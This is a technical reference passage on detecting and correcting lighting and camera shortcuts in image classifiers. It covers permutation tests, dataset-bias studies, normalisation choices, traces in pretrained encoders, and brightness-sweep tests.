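Collections photographed in controlled conditions need particular care. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes a comparison of well-known object collections in which classifiers saw only a small, seemingly blank piece of background. The classifiers scored well above chance, and the problem was worse in collections from controlled environments than in those gathered from the web. A fixed camera and lamp remove variation within a class, so any remaining difference between classes is easier to detect.

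### Checking whether the score is luck

A classifier that guesses between two equally common classes rarely gets exactly half of them right. It has less than a 5 percent chance of getting at least 15 right out of 20, 37 out of 60, or 1,038 out of 2,000. An accuracy of 60 percent is therefore consistent with guessing on 60 pictures, but overwhelming evidence against it on 2,000. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task*, a study that classified brain recordings, used thresholds like these because chance accuracy in small samples can exceed its theoretical value.

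These thresholds are only approximate for cross-validation, because the same pictures are used for training in one round and testing in another. A permutation test avoids this problem. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes it as a check on whether a classifier has found real class structure. The test shuffles the labels among the pictures, which breaks any link between statistics and class but keeps the class sizes, and then repeats the whole procedure. Doing this many times shows what accuracies chance can produce. Golland and Fischl proposed the method for comparing two groups of medical scans, where each scan contains a huge number of measurements but there are few training examples.

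*Covariance-based analysis of spindle-band EEG during declarative and non-declarative odor cueing*, another study of brain recordings, gives a recipe that works equally well for pictures. Its authors shuffled the labels 1,000 times, repeated the full cross-validation each time, and used the same divisions of the data as in the real analysis. They then computed

p = (number of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels + 1) / (1,000 + 1).

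If 12 of 1,000 shuffles matched or beat the real score, p would be 13/1,001, or about 0.013. Every step that uses the labels has to be repeated for each shuffle. If a developer picks the five statistics with the largest gaps just once, before shuffling, p will be too small.

If the pictures came from a few recording sessions, the tester should shuffle whole sessions, because pictures from one session share their light.

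A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap between the classes, but the cue may still be a poor predictor of the label. With 1,000 pictures per class, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in a single statistic would have a p of about 0.025, but the best rule using that statistic would be right only 52 percent of the time. That accuracy shows how much a classifier could gain from the shortcut.

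### Imbalance by chance and imbalance by collection

Two classes can differ in average brightness by chance, even if everyone photographed them in the same way. If there is no true difference, and brightness is measured in units of its standard deviation within a class, the difference between two averages of n pictures each has a variance of 2/n, as before, and a standard deviation of √(2/n). The following values are this reference's own illustration, calculated from the Gaussian model.

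| Pictures per class (n) | Spread of the gap | Chance that one statistic has a gap above 0.5 | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 26% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 0.26 | 5.3% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With 30 pictures per class, an audit of 20 statistics will more often than not find at least one with a gap above 0.5 in either direction, even when nothing is wrong with the collection. The last column assumes that the statistics are independent. Real statistics are correlated, which lowers the risk of a false alarm by an amount that is hard to calculate. A permutation test accounts for the correlation if the tester records the largest gap among all 20 statistics after each shuffle of the labels and compares the largest real gap with those values.

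Cross-validation alone doesn't show whether a brightness gap between the classes arose by chance, because random splitting carries the gap into both the training and test parts. With a gap of 0.5 in a pool of 60 pictures, a brightness rule could score close to 60 percent in cross-validation but would score 50 percent on new pictures.

Collecting fresh pictures separates the possible causes:

| Cause of the gap | Fresh pictures, same set-up | Fresh pictures, different set-up |
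|---|---|---|
| Chance | Disappears | Disappears |
| Way of collecting | Persists | Changes or disappears |
| The objects themselves | Persists | Usually persists |

The fresh sample also has to be large enough. Suppose the audit found a gap of 0.5. With 30 fresh pictures per class, the new gap will average 0 if the first was due to chance and 0.5 if it was real, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 in both cases. Treating the gap as real only if the new one exceeds 0.25 will then be wrong about 17 percent of the time. With 200 fresh pictures per class, the error rate falls to 0.6 percent. Even a real gap was probably inflated by chance if it was the largest of 20, so developers should expect it to be somewhat smaller in the fresh sample.

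*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) shows both kinds of difference on a large scale. Liu and He trained networks to name the collection that a picture came from. When the three collections were random samples from the same dataset, networks could reach 100 percent on the training pictures by memorising them, but scored about 33 percent on new pictures, the same as guessing. A network reached 84.7 percent on new pictures when the three collections had been gathered by different groups.

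Training on a million pictures from each real collection, instead of 10,000, raised accuracy on new pictures from 72.4 to 84.7 percent. But with the random samples, adding pictures only made memorising harder, until training failed altogether.

Adding pictures can therefore remove a brightness imbalance that arose by chance, but it makes an imbalance caused by how the pictures were collected easier to learn if the new ones come from the same set-up. A network trained on 30 pictures per class can still learn a rule from a chance imbalance, just as it can from a real difference.

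### Comparing the score with the network's

Suppose the statistics-only classifier is given a handful of brightness numbers per picture and the network is given the whole picture, yet both get 69 percent of the same test pictures right. This is a good reason to suspect that the network learned little besides brightness, but it could also have reached 69 percent by using a faint shape.

Comparing the network's answers with the brightness rule's picture by picture gives more information than comparing their total scores. A network that had learned the rule would agree with it on nearly every picture. If the network used a cue unrelated to brightness, they would agree only when both were right or both were wrong, which happens on 0.691² + 0.309², or 57 percent, of the pictures.

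Even close agreement between a network and a brightness rule does not prove that the network uses brightness. A beetle with pale wing cases makes the whole picture lighter, so a network that recognised the wing cases would give much the same answers as the rule. Finding out which cue the network uses requires changing the brightness of the pictures and checking whether its answers change.

A network that scores much higher than brightness alone would allow may still depend on brightness. The single neuron in the earlier example ended with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with the 69.1 percent that brightness alone gives, but fell to 81.4 percent without the lighting difference.

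A statistics-only score near chance is more reassuring, provided the sample is large enough, because a brightness rule would then have done little to reduce the training error. However, the score covers only global statistics. If a lamp stood to the left of one class and to the right of the other, the average brightness, contrast and histogram could be identical in both classes, but which side of the image was brighter would still predict the label.

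### Predicting race from the pixel values of X-rays

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shades of grey alone were enough to make this prediction. They used 298,827 X-rays from three American academic health centres and a public collection called MIMIC-CXR. For each X-ray, they counted how many pixels had each of 255 grey values and ignored where those pixels were. They left out pure black, which often comes from later processing such as rotating the image.

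They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random member of the target class a higher score than a random member of the other class. Guessing gives 50 percent. In the Gaussian model,

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2),

because the difference between two random pictures has √2 times the spread of one. The best reported result was 77.24 percent, for separating Black patients from all others. It came from gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This corresponds to a class gap of about 1.06.

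This figure calls for caution because the same trees reached only 60.0 percent on MIMIC-CXR alone and 65.8 percent on all the other X-rays together. The mixture of sources is a better explanation for the higher combined figure than the size of the dataset. Burns and colleagues observe that performance generally rose with dataset size, but MIMIC-CXR supplies about two thirds of the X-rays and gave one of the weakest results. Black patients account for about 18 percent of the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and 40 percent of the rest, so a classifier that only identified the source would have an AUROC of about 63 percent, by this reference's calculation from the published counts.

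The headline AUROC of 77.2 percent may also be a mistake. Burns and colleagues list it for the trees beside an accuracy of 68.5 percent, which is lower than the 74.6 percent that always answering "not Black" would achieve. Their neural network has nearly the same two numbers in reverse, an accuracy of 77.0 percent and an AUROC of 68.4 percent. If the figures for the trees were swapped, the trees' AUROC was 68.5 percent. The highest AUROC for race would then be 75.2 percent, which a neural network reached when separating Black patients from all others on X-rays taken with one model of machine at a single voltage.

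The main finding doesn't depend on this, since grey values did better than guessing in every source. Chance is also an implausible explanation. Burns and colleagues repeatedly split patients of the same race into random halves and tested whether grey values differed between the halves. Ten of the 240 tests had a p-value below 0.05, when about twelve would be expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

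It is less clear whether the difference comes from the equipment or the patients. Burns and colleagues also selected 5,718 X-rays from a single model of machine, with the same voltage and a narrow range of exposures, all of male inpatients aged 60 to 80. A neural network using only grey values still distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 67.1 percent, so equipment settings can't explain the whole difference. Burns and colleagues point out that the grey-value counts still reflect a patient's build, so the cue could be something like obesity.

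On full X-rays from the same model of machine, a convolutional network had an AUROC of 99 percent. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear whether such networks use the grey-value cue at all.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, had already found that the average brightness of different tissues in MIMIC-CXR X-rays gave an AUROC of 50 percent for predicting race, no better than guessing. The 60 percent that Burns and colleagues got from the same collection must therefore come from something more detailed than those averages, such as the shape of the histogram.

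Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on degraded X-rays. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency components, including average brightness, and leaves edges and fine texture. Networks still performed well after filtering so severe that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the pictures were X-rays. Shrinking the X-rays removes fine detail instead. Performance stayed above chance at 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves only 16 patches of grey, and the AUROC exceeded 95 percent at 160 by 160 pixels and above.

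Coarse brightness therefore contains some information about race, but much more is present elsewhere. Networks can predict race without average brightness, though a network trained on ordinary X-rays may still use it. The networks in these experiments were trained separately on each filter's images, so they had to use whatever information was left.

### Naming the dataset

Another way to study differences between image collections is to train a network to predict which collection a picture came from. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this task in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". Liu and He revived it with much larger collections, including YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. On these three collections, twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent accuracy, while the network reached 84.7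 percent.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information from the pictures in three collections (YFCC, CC and DataComp) and trained a new network to identify each picture's collection from what remained. In one test, they replaced every picture with a plain rectangle of its mean colour. The network still identified the right collection 48.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. YFCC was easy to recognise because it was much darker than the other two, but the network often confused CC with DataComp.

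| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mean colour | 48.5% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Low-frequency components | 70.4% |
| High-frequency components | 79.2% |
| Whole picture | 82.0% |

Shuffling an image's pixels preserves all of its global statistics, but using them all raised accuracy by less than four points over mean colour alone. A different network, ResNet-34, reached 60.8 percent on shuffled pixels, so the first result isn't an upper limit. The accuracy measured in a statistics-only audit depends partly on the model, so it is worth trying more than one.

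Zeng and colleagues also found that DataComp contains many images of products on white backgrounds, whereas YFCC contains more outdoor scenes. So at least part of the brightness difference probably comes from what people photographed rather than from their cameras.

Liu and He argued that the networks must be using more than low-level traces. When they randomly changed the colours of both training and test pictures, accuracy fell only from 84.7 to 81.1 percent, and it also stayed high with noise or moderate blurring. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this. They noticed that the collections differ in the original size of their pictures, and that resizing them to a standard size leaves faint traces that changing the colours doesn't remove.

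Trained networks classified 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Each network labeled between 746 and 831 of them as DataComp. For textures of 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the most common label was CC. Shrinking all pictures to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224 by 224 lowered accuracy from 84–87 percent to 68–72 percent.

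Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the pictures without source labels. They used features from DINOv2, a pretrained encoder that responds mostly to content, and the groups matched the sources only 47 percent of the time. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. They also compare the search for low-level cues to Whac-a-Mole, because a network deprived of one cue will find another.

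The texture experiment is convincing evidence that networks use traces of picture size, but the claim about content goes too far. Shrinking pictures to 112 pixels also destroys real detail, and accuracy afterwards was still twice that of guessing. Grouping without labels finds only the most prominent divisions among pictures, which may not be the ones between collections. Zeng and colleagues had also replaced each picture with a one-sentence description, which has no resizing traces, and a language model still named the source correctly 63.8 percent of the time.

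The criticism doesn't affect the result for mean colour, because a plain rectangle looks the same at any size, but it matters when interpreting a network's score on a collection with several sources. If one class came mostly from small files and another from large ones, a network could far outperform the brightness statistics without recognising any objects.

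## What preprocessing and pretrained networks leave of the cue

A brightness gap in the stored pictures matters only if it reaches the part of the network that assigns labels. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern argues that ordinary practice stops it on the way, and that a convolutional network trained in the usual manner is "highly unlikely" to fail as in the tank story. The argument, which Gwern framed around the networks of 2017, has five main parts:

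- Software standardises the pixel values before training, which tends to wipe out overall brightness.
- Developers augment the training pictures, often by lightening and darkening them.
- Convolutions favour edges and small patterns over averages of the whole picture.
- Large collections such as ImageNet contain a million pictures in 1,000 classes from many people, places and cameras, so a cheap trick rarely works for many classes at once.
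- Anyone with only a few hundred pictures normally starts from a network pretrained on such a collection, and often keeps its lower layers fixed.

### Two kinds of standardisation

"Standardising" can mean two operations, and only one removes brightness. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, gives one set of constants for all its pretrained image models. Users subtract 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values and divide the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The constants come from ImageNet and are the same for every picture, so differences in brightness between pictures remain.

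In the first worked example, the two classes had average brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55 and a spread of 0.10. Standardising with the constants for green changes the averages to −0.03 and 0.42, and both their difference and the spread to 0.45. So d' is still 1, and a brightness rule is still right 69.1 percent of the time. Any other fixed constants would give the same result, because they scale the difference and the spread by the same factor. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, likewise note that ImageNet standardisation only rescales the network's input.

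The other operation uses each picture's own statistics. TensorFlow's *tf.image.per_image_standardization* replaces every pixel value x with

z = (x − m) / s,

where m and s are the picture's mean and contrast, with a small minimum for s so that a blank picture doesn't cause a division by zero. Suppose a lamp changes every x to c·x + b. The mean becomes c·m + b and the contrast c·s, so

(c·x + b − c·m − b) / (c·s) = (x − m) / s.

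Standardising each image separately cancels the lamp's effect, whether the lamp adds light or multiplies it. Gwern's first reason is therefore correct for per-image standardisation, but not for normalisation with fixed constants, which PyTorch's pretrained models require.

Per-image standardisation leaves several traces of the lighting, including saturation. A picture with equal numbers of pixels at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 has standardised values of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and adding 0.1 to every pixel doesn't change them. Adding 0.4 instead would raise the lightest pixels to 1.2, but software clips them to the limit of 1. The pixels are then at 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, which standardise to −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. A network can detect that half the pixels share the top value.

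A camera's tone curve, which lightens the middle greys more than the extremes, also changes the shape of the histogram in a way that subtraction and division can't undo. A picture lit by a lamp on the left remains lighter on that side. Tint can survive too, because TensorFlow's function computes a single mean over all three colour channels, so a reddish picture still has higher red values than blue ones.

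Standardising leaves another trace of brightness in very dim pictures, whose shades become visibly coarser. Image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, so a picture with a contrast of 0.20 has about 51 steps per standard deviation, and one with a contrast of 0.02 has about five. Standardising gives both pictures the same contrast, so the steps between shades are larger in the dim one.

The operation also destroys real evidence. Imagine a uniformly dark beetle that covers a share p of a uniformly light background. Its standardised value works out as

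z = −√((1 − p) / p),

which doesn't depend on how dark the beetle is. A black beetle and a grey one of the same size would give identical pictures. But the value does depend on size: it is −3 for a beetle that covers 10 percent of the picture and −1.2 for one that covers 40 percent. If someone photographed one species from closer up, standardisation would turn that difference in distance into a difference in shade. In a CT scan, the amount of air around the patient would alter the value of the tumour in the same way.

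### Equalisation and greyscale

Histogram equalisation goes further by replacing each pixel's value with its rank, the share of pixels that are equally dark or darker. The four greys in the example become 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Applying a tone curve first doesn't change the result if the curve keeps the greys in order, so equalisation removes almost every global statistic of a grey picture. It leaves saturated pixels tied and doesn't remove shading across the frame.

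Equalisation can also exaggerate small differences. *Contrast Enhancement or Noise Reduction?* (2026), a study of cervical cell images, warns that equalisation amplifies noise in pictures with uniform backgrounds or delicate textures. CLAHE, a common alternative, equalises small tiles separately and blends them at the borders. It also limits how much contrast can rise in each tile, which reduces noise amplification but leaves part of the original brightness difference.

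Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's three colour values with one weighted average. This removes tint but leaves a brightness gap unchanged if the lamp lightened all three colours equally.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves | Real evidence it can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constants | Nothing | The whole cue | None |
| Per-image standardisation | Mean brightness and contrast | Histogram shape, shading, saturation, sometimes tint | How light or dark an object is |
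| Histogram equalisation | Nearly all grey-level statistics | Shading, saturation | Lightness, and how strongly areas differ |
| CLAHE | Part of the brightness, contrast and shading | The rest, and tint if applied to lightness only | Differences in lightness between regions |
| Greyscale | Tint | Brightness, contrast and shading | Colour |

### What normalisation achieves on real collections

Rahman and colleagues tested several corrections on photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned five pretrained convolutional networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, using one of three public collections at a time, each with 485 to 705 pictures. They tested each network on held-out pictures from the same collection and on the other two collections. Their baseline closely resembled the workflow Gwern had in mind, with ImageNet pretraining, fixed constants and random changes of up to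 20 percent in brightness and contrast.

| Correction | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, other collections |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.913 | 0.702 |
| Grey-world | 0.920 | 0.696 |
| CLAHE | 0.915 | 0.712 |
| Ben Graham | 0.910 | 0.733 |
| LAB reference | 0.910 | 0.755 |

Grey-world rescales the three colour channels to the same mean but keeps their average, so mean brightness doesn't change. The Ben Graham method subtracts a blurred copy of the picture, which removes added light and gradual shading, much as the Laplacian did in the tank research at Philco-Ford. LAB reference normalisation gives every picture the same mean and spread in lightness and in two colour channels.

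These results fit a cue in brightness or contrast, because the correction that kept brightness didn't help and the one that fixed both statistics helped most. However, LAB also fixes the colours, and the collections differ in patients, cropping and perhaps labelling rules. About three quarters of the drop remained with LAB. At the decision thresholds chosen on the original collection, LAB led to fewer false positives but more missed diseased eyes.

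AUROC within the same collection hardly changed, so a developer using a random-split test would have had no reason to prefer LAB. Grey-world would have scored slightly higher on that test, although it did worst on other collections.

Traces of the recording site can survive much stronger colour correction. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify which hospital had supplied a stained tissue slide. Average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types and stayed above 0.85 with every correction they tried. Greyscale methods reduced it most. The corrections evened out some averages and spreads of pixel values but had little effect on texture, which depends on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other.

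They also ran a controlled test on 69 slides from a single hospital, giving 23 of them an artificial staining defect. A network identified the altered slides with an AUROC of 1.00. Greyscale conversion, again the most effective correction, lowered this only to 0.934.

The choice of intensity normalisation method may matter more on new data than on familiar data. *A Systematic Benchmark of Intensity Normalisation Methods for 3D Knee MRI Segmentation* (2026), which studied outlining tissues rather than classifying pictures, found that the method explained little of the variation in results. But on scans from another dataset, performance fell most with min-max scaling, which rescales each scan's brightness using its darkest and lightest points, and least with Nyúl's method, which aligns the histograms of different scans.

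### Augmentation and convolutions

Ordinary augmentation weakens a brightness cue but leaves most of it. In the worked example, multiplying each picture's brightness by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 widens the spread within a class from 0.10 to about 0.116. The class gap falls from 1 to 0.86, and the accuracy of a brightness rule on the augmented pictures from 69 to 67 percent. Factors between 0.6 and 1.4 lower the gap to about 0.65 and the accuracy to 63 percent. Rahman and colleagues combined this wider range with changes in contrast, saturation and hue, and reached an AUROC of 0.754 on the other collections, almost the same as with LAB.

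Convolutions tend to respond to edges, but they can also respond to brightness. A filter multiplies a small patch of pixels by weights and adds up the products, so adding b to every pixel changes its output by b times the sum of the weights. An edge filter's weights sum to zero, so the added light doesn't change its output. But training can produce filters whose weights don't sum to zero, and even an edge filter's output changes when the light is multiplied. If a lamp is 20 percent stronger, every edge is 20 percent stronger too.

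Many networks also surround the picture with a border of zeros, which creates an artificial edge whose height depends on the picture's brightness. Near the end, a typical convolutional classifier averages each filter's output over the whole picture, which is the operation a brightness rule needs. The experiments described earlier confirm that this design doesn't block such cues, because the convolutional networks in them used class averages early in training.

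### Camera traces in pretrained encoders

A developer's few hundred pictures may all come from two afternoons, so the variety of ImageNet can protect a classifier trained on them only if the pretrained encoder ignores how a picture was taken. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for this in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They froze each encoder's weights and trained a linear classifier on its features to identify how they had processed a picture or which camera had taken it.

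Encoders that learn by matching pictures to captions, such as CLIP, carried the strongest traces of image processing. The best of them revealed the degree of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80 percent of the time, where chance is 17 percent for compression and 33 percent for the other two. Some encoders trained on labels, mainly of the ConvNeXt design, also carried strong traces. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions by matching altered copies of the same picture, generally carried the weakest.

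To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and covered the central 95 percent of each one to limit clues from its content. All the caption-trained encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20 percent of the time, and some did so more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

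The closest test to one of brightness itself, as opposed to JPEG compression or camera make, used ImageNet-ES, a collection of ImageNet pictures recaptured under different lighting and camera settings. Features from every type of encoder predicted the shutter speed and the sensor's sensitivity to light well above chance. Both settings affect how bright a picture is, so the features very probably record brightness, although blur and noise could also have helped predict the settings.

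These traces can change which pictures an encoder treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues processed training pictures in different ways, then classified pictures by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the feature space. Accuracy fell only slightly when the processing was mixed at random. For some encoders, it changed much more when all pictures of the correct class were processed one way and all others another way. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used each picture to search for its partner, the picture of the same subject from the other camera. One encoder found the partner almost every time when the other pictures in the search came from the partner's type of camera, but less than 85 percent of the time when they came from the same type of camera as the picture used to search.

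*Invisible Shortcuts*, published in August 2026, proposes that encoders become sensitive to these traces because the traces help predict the labels during pretraining. It measures the link between JPEG settings and class with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value is 0.047 for the standard ImageNet collection and 0.067 for the larger version with about 21,000 classes. With so many classes, some association arises by chance, about 0.028 and 0.039 by this reference's calculation under the usual formula. Even allowing for this, the link is stronger in the larger collection, and encoders trained on it were more sensitive to the traces. A larger and more varied collection therefore doesn't necessarily have weaker shortcuts.

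In the main experiment, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the share of pictures that received their class's settings rather than random ones, and trained a new ResNet50 for each share. As the share rose, the network's features carried more information about JPEG settings, and also about resizing, camera make and aperture. Accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between settings and class, the only kind a random split would have produced, but fell on the original test pictures when the link was strong.

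A second experiment varied the natural correlation between camera settings and topics across three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures, with Cramér's V values of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The strongest correlation again made the encoders most sensitive. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the correlation causes the sensitivity.

Augmentation during pretraining reduces what is left of the cue. The following figures from *Invisible Shortcuts* are for ResNet50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, with and without added colour changes, greyscale and blur. For JPEG settings and resizing, "distraction" is the difference in accuracy between tests where the right answers share the test picture's processing and tests where the wrong answers share it. For camera type, the network is given a photograph and has to find its partner, which always comes from the other type of camera. Distraction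 is then the difference in how often it succeeds between tests where the wrong answers come from the partner's camera type and tests where they come from the given photograph's type.

| Measure | Standard training | Added augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying JPEG settings (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Distraction by JPEG settings | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 points | 1.8 points |
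| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Accuracy on content | 78.2% | 77.3% |

DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, uses the same augmentations, which helps explain why it is among the least sensitive. It is still somewhat sensitive because two altered copies of one picture share traces of the camera, which help the encoder match them. Augmentation doesn't fully explain the differences between encoders, since Ramos and colleagues point out that SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder, carries weaker JPEG traces than CLIP without such heavy augmentation.

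Pretraining therefore offers partial protection. The distraction in an ordinary ResNet50 is only a few points, but a small collection in which each class was photographed with its own lamp or camera brings it out. Gwern also expected developers to notice a brightness detector because its filters would look like noise. Noisy filters are unlikely after fine-tuning, since the lower layers start with normal edge filters regardless of how the upper layers use them.

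### Choosing a set-up for a few hundred images

The choice of normalisation depends on whether brightness is real evidence. For calibrated measurements such as CT values, fixed constants are right because they preserve the measurement. If the brightness gap comes from the lamp, a sensible default is to rescale every picture to the average mean and spread of the training pictures, then apply the encoder's own constants. This keeps the input within the range the encoder was trained on. Rescaling each colour channel separately also removes tint, so developers should avoid it when colour distinguishes the classes. No correction can restore saturated pixels, so it is better to retake those pictures.

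A frozen self-supervised encoder with a small linear classifier on top is the safer start. It carries weaker traces, and training has far fewer parameters to estimate. Saleknia and Sabokrou compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 at identifying which collection a picture came from, where much of the available signal was a trace of resizing. A linear classifier on frozen features was right 66.9 percent of the time, and fine-tuning the last stage raised this to 85.7 percent. Some of the gain may have come from content, but fine-tuning gives a network more ways to exploit whatever separates the labels.

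Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent a shortcut, since the linear classifier can use any brightness information in the features. The smallest DINOv2 model outputs 384 numbers per picture, enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 300 pictures. The classifier therefore needs a strong penalty on large weights. Fine-tuning the encoder may still be worthwhile for images unlike web photographs, such as microscope slides, if it does better under a held-out condition.

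After normalising, the developer should repeat the statistics-only audit and then try to predict the recording session from the pictures. *Bridging traditional and deep learning methods in H&E histological image normalization* describes a similar check, in which a network is trained to tell two scanners apart before and after normalisation. With a small collection, the developer should run this check within one class, because the network could otherwise identify the session from the objects photographed in it.

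Photographing the same objects under both lamps is a more sensitive check. *SCORPION* (2025), a collection of tissue samples scanned on several scanners, shows why pairing helps. Images from different scanners overlapped heavily when the researchers plotted all the samples together, but separated easily in a pretrained encoder's features when they compared scans of the same tissue.

With a frozen encoder and a linear classifier, paired pictures can also be used to measure how much the lamp affects the decision. If f₁ and f₂ are the features of one object under the two lamps and w is the classifier's weight vector, switching from the second lamp to the first changes the score by exactly w·(f₁ − f₂). If the average scores of the two classes differ by 2, an average shift of 0.1 would be harmless for most pictures, while a shift of 1.5 would be almost as large as the difference between the classes.

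## Editing test images to see what the model uses

Developers can change the brightness of their existing test images in software and check whether the model's answers change. Nothing else in the image changes, so any change in the answer comes from the edit. Developers can learn much the same by photographing every object under two lamps, but that takes time, and the objects may no longer be available. Editing the images also requires no retraining. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) recommends this kind of comparison, with and without a suspected artefact, when developers know which artefact to look for.

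It is best to edit the stored image before any standardisation, so that the test covers every step from the image file to the label. If each image is standardised separately, the test will show almost no dependence on added light, which is the correct result for that set-up.

### A brightness sweep

A brightness sweep adds the same amount b to every pixel of every test picture, repeats this for several values of b, and records accuracy separately for each class. In the first worked example (class averages of 0.45 and 0.55, a spread of 0.10 and a threshold of 0.50), adding b moves both classes but not the threshold, so the brightness rule's accuracy becomes

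light class: Φ((0.05 + b) / 0.10)
dark class: Φ((0.05 − b) / 0.10).

The table compares this rule with the fully trained neuron from the earlier example, which uses a pattern (class gap 2) and brightness (class gap 1). The neuron's accuracy is Φ((2.5 ± b/0.10) / √5), with the plus sign for the light class. All the figures are illustrative and were created for this reference.

| Shift b | Brightness only: dark / light class | Overall | Pattern and brightness: dark / light class | Overall |
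|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 93.3% / 30.9% | 62.1% | 94.1% / 74.9% | 84.5% |
| −0.05 | 84.1% / 50.0% | 67.1% | 91.0% / 81.4% | 86.2% |
| 0 | 69.1% / 69.1% | 69.1% | 86.8% / 86.8% | 86.8% |
| +0.05 | 50.0% / 84.1% | 67.1% | 81.4% / 91.0% | 86.2% |
| +0.10 | 30.9% / 93.3% | 62.1% | 74.9% / 94.1% | 84.5% |

If a classifier uses a brightness shortcut, shifting the brightness of the test images raises its accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other, and shifting it the opposite way reverses the effect. Overall accuracy mostly hides this. A shift of 0.10 lowers the neuron's overall accuracy by only 2.3 points but leaves its accuracy on the two classes 19 points apart.

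General damage looks different, because accuracy falls in both classes whichever way the brightness moves. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a large sweep on six older networks. They took 50,000 ImageNet pictures and multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.5 to 2.9. ResNet50 was right 85.8 percent of the time on the original pictures, 80.0 percent at half the brightness, 71.6 percent at double and 53.9 percent at the highest level. The other networks also did best at or very near the original brightness. (These scores are unusually high for ResNet50, so the sample may have included pictures from its training set.)

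This looks like general damage, but overall accuracy can't confirm it, because the brightness-only rule in the table also does best at the original brightness and gets worse as images get lighter or darker. Hu and colleagues don't report results by class, so some classes could have improved as the images got lighter.

Large brightness shifts can also favour one class, because a network may assign any image too damaged to recognise to the same default class. That class then gains predictions at both ends of the sweep. Small shifts are the most informative, since they saturate few pixels and leave the objects easy to recognise.

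Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test for frequency cues in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* They removed one frequency at a time from a class's test pictures and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's error rose. They then kept only the top 5 percent of frequencies for that class in test pictures from every class. If the network still recognised the class but also put many other pictures in it, as it did with Siamese cats and container ships, they took this as a sign of a shortcut. A brightness sweep produces the same combination. At a shift of +0.10, the brightness-only rule recognises 93.3 percent of the light class but also gives that label to 69.1 percent of the dark class.

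It helps to record the network's score as well as its label. The score is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the light class. For the best brightness rule in the example, the score rises by (0.55 − 0.45) / 0.10² = 10 per unit of brightness, so adding 0.05 raises it by 0.5 for every picture. That changes only some of the labels, which matters when there are only a few dozen test pictures.

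### Swapping the brightness of the classes

A swap test gives each picture the brightness typical of the other class. In the example, the test subtracts 0.10 from every light-class picture and adds 0.10 to every dark-class picture. The brightness-only rule then changes its answer on 38 percent of the pictures, and its accuracy falls from 69.1 to 30.9 percent. The neuron that uses both cues changes its answer on 12 percent, and its accuracy falls from 86.8 to 74.9 percent. The edit is similar to, but much simpler than, the one Belrose and colleagues used to give pictures the pixel statistics of another class.

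Giving all the pictures the same mean brightness is a weaker test. It would reduce the neuron's accuracy only to 84.1 percent, because it removes the brightness cue without making it point to the wrong answer.

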